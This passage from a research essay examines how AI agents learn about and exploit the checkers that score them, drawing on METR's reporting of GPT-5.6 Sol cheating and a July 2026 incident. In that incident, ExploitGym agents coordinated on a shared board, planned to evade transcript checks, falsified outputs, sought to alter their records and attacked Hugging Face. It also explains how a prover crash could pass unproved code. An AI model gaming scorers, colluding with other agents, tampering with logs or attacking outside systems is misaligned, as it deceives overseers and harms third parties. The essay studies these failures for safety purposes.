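| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. An operator who trusted the automated scorers would have arrived at roughly the figure in the last row. Even the first row could be too high or too low. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success and raises the estimate, while detected cheating lowers it if the model could have solved the task properly.

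GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. Few tasks are long enough to be informative about such a capable model, so a small number of results can change the estimate a lot. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of these tasks. The 24-fold gap between the first and last rows is therefore not a cheating rate. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks influence how often a model cheats.

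A model that cheats often may or may not represent where a scorer errs. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In both cases it gathered information about the check rather than finding an answer by luck. But a model can acquire a habit of looking for hidden answers because this earned rewards in training, without representing what a particular scorer overlooks. METR observed the model reasoning about its evaluation environment, but a count of cheating attempts cannot establish whether that reasoning caused them.

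### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident believed

An incident in July 2026 provides much more of this reasoning. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

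Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the program. But after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. For about two days before the attack on Hugging Face, most of the activity on the board was aimed at getting around this second check. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented it, so an agent that just submitted its flag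 would have passed.

This mistake helps distinguish feedback search from planning based on a representation of the checker. The check the agents feared never returned a verdict, so they could not have learned to defeat it from the scorer's feedback. Their behaviour also fits their stated belief. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, which makes sense only if the scorer reads transcripts. Earlier training with scorers that did read transcripts might have encouraged such caution, but the agents also discussed this scorer's supposed rules in detail.

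The mistake also shows that the agents did not know where the scorer was wrong. Its actual weakness was that it checked only the flag, and they already had everything they needed to exploit this. Some may eventually have done so, but METR did not carefully investigate the agents' final submissions, and many of the most important agents stopped abruptly before they could finish.

The agents clearly met two of the four conditions for deliberately exploiting a gate: a passing score served their goal, and they expected a check. They did not correctly represent where the check failed, and as of July 13 METR had seen no sign that they had found a general way to defeat the scorer they imagined. Their efforts fit the definition of adversarial Goodhart but were not successful error-aware planning.

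One agent had prepared to interfere with the scoring process when it submitted its work. It abandoned the plan after estimating that interfering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of failing the task.

### Learning about a scorer that runs only once

An ExploitGym agent normally cannot learn from the scorer, because scoring starts after the agent has made its final submission and its run is over. Some agents on the message board got around this limit. When they had little of their budget left, they arranged for information about the scorer to reach the other agents after their own final submissions, even though they risked failing their tasks and could not benefit from the result. One of these experiments revealed part of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used it to plan more precise experiments.

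Limiting each agent to one submission does little if hundreds of agents share what they learn. An operator would have to limit what the whole group can learn from the checker.

The agents had also learned from earlier searches to leave messages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in training in May accidentally left a file in a shared software service while trying to reach files it could not access. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note there asking for a missing file, and others soon found such notes and added their own. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behaviour, which probably made the idea more obvious to the agents in July. One long search had produced knowledge that others could use with little effort, as when a human expert learned KataGo's weakness from an adversary's games.

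### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR judged that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs, and less to steal answers. METR had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives in the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
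|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling agent named the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. This ranking is much less certain than the finding that almost all the agents were interested in the scorer. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and considers the two motives hard to tell apart. If a quarter of the 60 belonged in the other group, the groups would be equal. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

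The labeller, GPT-5.6 Sol, is another source of doubt. It was one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR noticed that it often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule that out.

OpenAI instead explains the behaviour as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. The accounts overlap, since 89 of the 100 agents also wanted solutions or records. Two observations support METR's ranking. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and most of the work on the board before the attack concerned the scorer. The difference matters because a stolen answer exploits a leak in the test, whereas information about the scorer could help get any answer accepted.

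Neither account describes agents in general. METR's transcripts come only from agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and investigators examined the transcripts because something had gone wrong. The figure of 97 out of 100 therefore does not estimate how often agents reason about their scorers.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

An agent's written reasoning may omit information that influences its choices, or include beliefs that do not affect them. In the July incident, the agents' reasoning was unusually frank. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." In June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it approved of OpenAI's practice of not training models on their reasoning, because such training could teach them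 to conceal their intentions. It warned that if later models showed much less bad behaviour, they might only have learned to evade detection.

The transcripts also had problems. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and around half did under a looser definition. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified outputs. METR describes these as small and obvious tests, though it could have missed subtler falsifications. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. METR estimates that, apart from these alterations, the transcripts are missing slightly less than a tenth of the agents' activity on the board.

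Reasoning about a grader doesn't always lead to exploiting it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic noticed that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. The effects on its behaviour appeared modest, but Anthropic thought the trend worth watching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports no new concerning alignment properties, but that category is broader and doesn't single out reasoning about graders.

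Instructions can also make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's products instead of the simpler ones used in its research. The test measures attacks, not false acceptance, but it illustrates why we can't predict whether an agent will exploit a weakness just from the fact that it knows about it.

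### Longer runs and tasks without a solution

The incident also provides some evidence about search strength. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board, though longer runs may just have given them more time to come across it. The finding supports a link between longer runs and attempts to get around the rules. It does not show how the rate of false acceptance changes with search, because joining the board is not the same as falsely passing a check.

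Task difficulty also mattered. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no model had ever produced a correct answer. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. A planner behind a gate could face the same situation if no safe plan achieves its objective. If the checker then passes a plan that achieves the objective, it has accepted an unsafe plan, however accurate it is on ordinary plans.

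ExploitGym may have accepted such answers before. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. If this holds for the tasks as well, at least 269 have no legitimate solution. Yet models had produced correct answers to all but 198 tasks, so at least 71 of those answers would have come by an unintended route. The estimate may be too high, and OpenAI has not reported a count of such answers, but a scorer that checks only the flag would be expected to accept them.

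Rewards in training can turn accidental discoveries into habits. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI's review of the models' reasoning found that cheating and unauthorized probing of infrastructure both increased during training runs that contributed to the incident. Rewarding accepted answers is enough to explain such an increase.

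### Faults in formally verified systems

The scorers in these cases were not formal verifiers, so none of the cases shows an AI planner passing a formal check because of errors in its world model. A study of systems that people had proved correct is more relevant to formal verification, although it involved no AI planner.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined the research systems IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. In each system, several computers cooperate to store data or provide a service, even when messages are lost or machines fail. The developers had proved that the main programs meet a specification, but the proofs rely on assumptions about everything outside those programs, including the network, the operating system and the disk. These assumptions correspond to the checking model, because the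 proofs guarantee nothing in situations that the assumptions wrongly exclude.

The researchers found 16 faults by reading the code and testing the systems. Some faults crashed servers, and others returned wrong results or invalidated the guarantee.

| Where the fault lay | Faults |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved program to its surroundings | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
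| The proved protocols | 0 |

The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, since the researchers found no protocol errors, which are common in unverified distributed systems. Eleven of the 16 faults occurred at the boundary with the environment, where the network, operating system or connecting code behaved differently from what the proof assumed.

Some of these faults would eventually have appeared in ordinary use. In Chapar, a duplicated message could make the stored data inconsistent, and networks sometimes duplicate messages by accident. A sound over-approximation of the network would have allowed for duplicates. In Verdi, a crash while the system was saving its state could lose data. Such faults can make a plan fail even when the planner has no information about them, and they are more likely to appear the longer the system runs.

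Other faults are more useful to someone who knows about them. One in Verdi let a client insert extra commands into a request. An ordinary client might trigger it by accident with an unusual input, but a request must be carefully constructed to make the server carry out a chosen command. In IronFleet, the tool that ran the proofs could treat a crash of the prover as a successful proof. A programmer might run into this by chance, but an AI system that wrote programs for verification and knew of the fault could try to crash the prover deliberately to get an unproved program approved.

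The study did not measure how often either kind of fault would arise in everyday operation, because the researchers were looking for gaps in the proofs. Their results do suggest that it is possible to know where errors are likely to be without knowing the exact errors. After finding that most faults lay at the boundary between verified and unverified code, the researchers built a testing toolkit that concentrates on those parts, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 faults. A planner that knew this about the boundary could search only there and find specific errors it did not already know about.

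Operators can also use this knowledge to test the boundary before an adversary does, though they would have to repeat the tests as the system changes. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap. Such changes can make one of a proof's assumptions about the environment false even though the proof remains mathematically correct.
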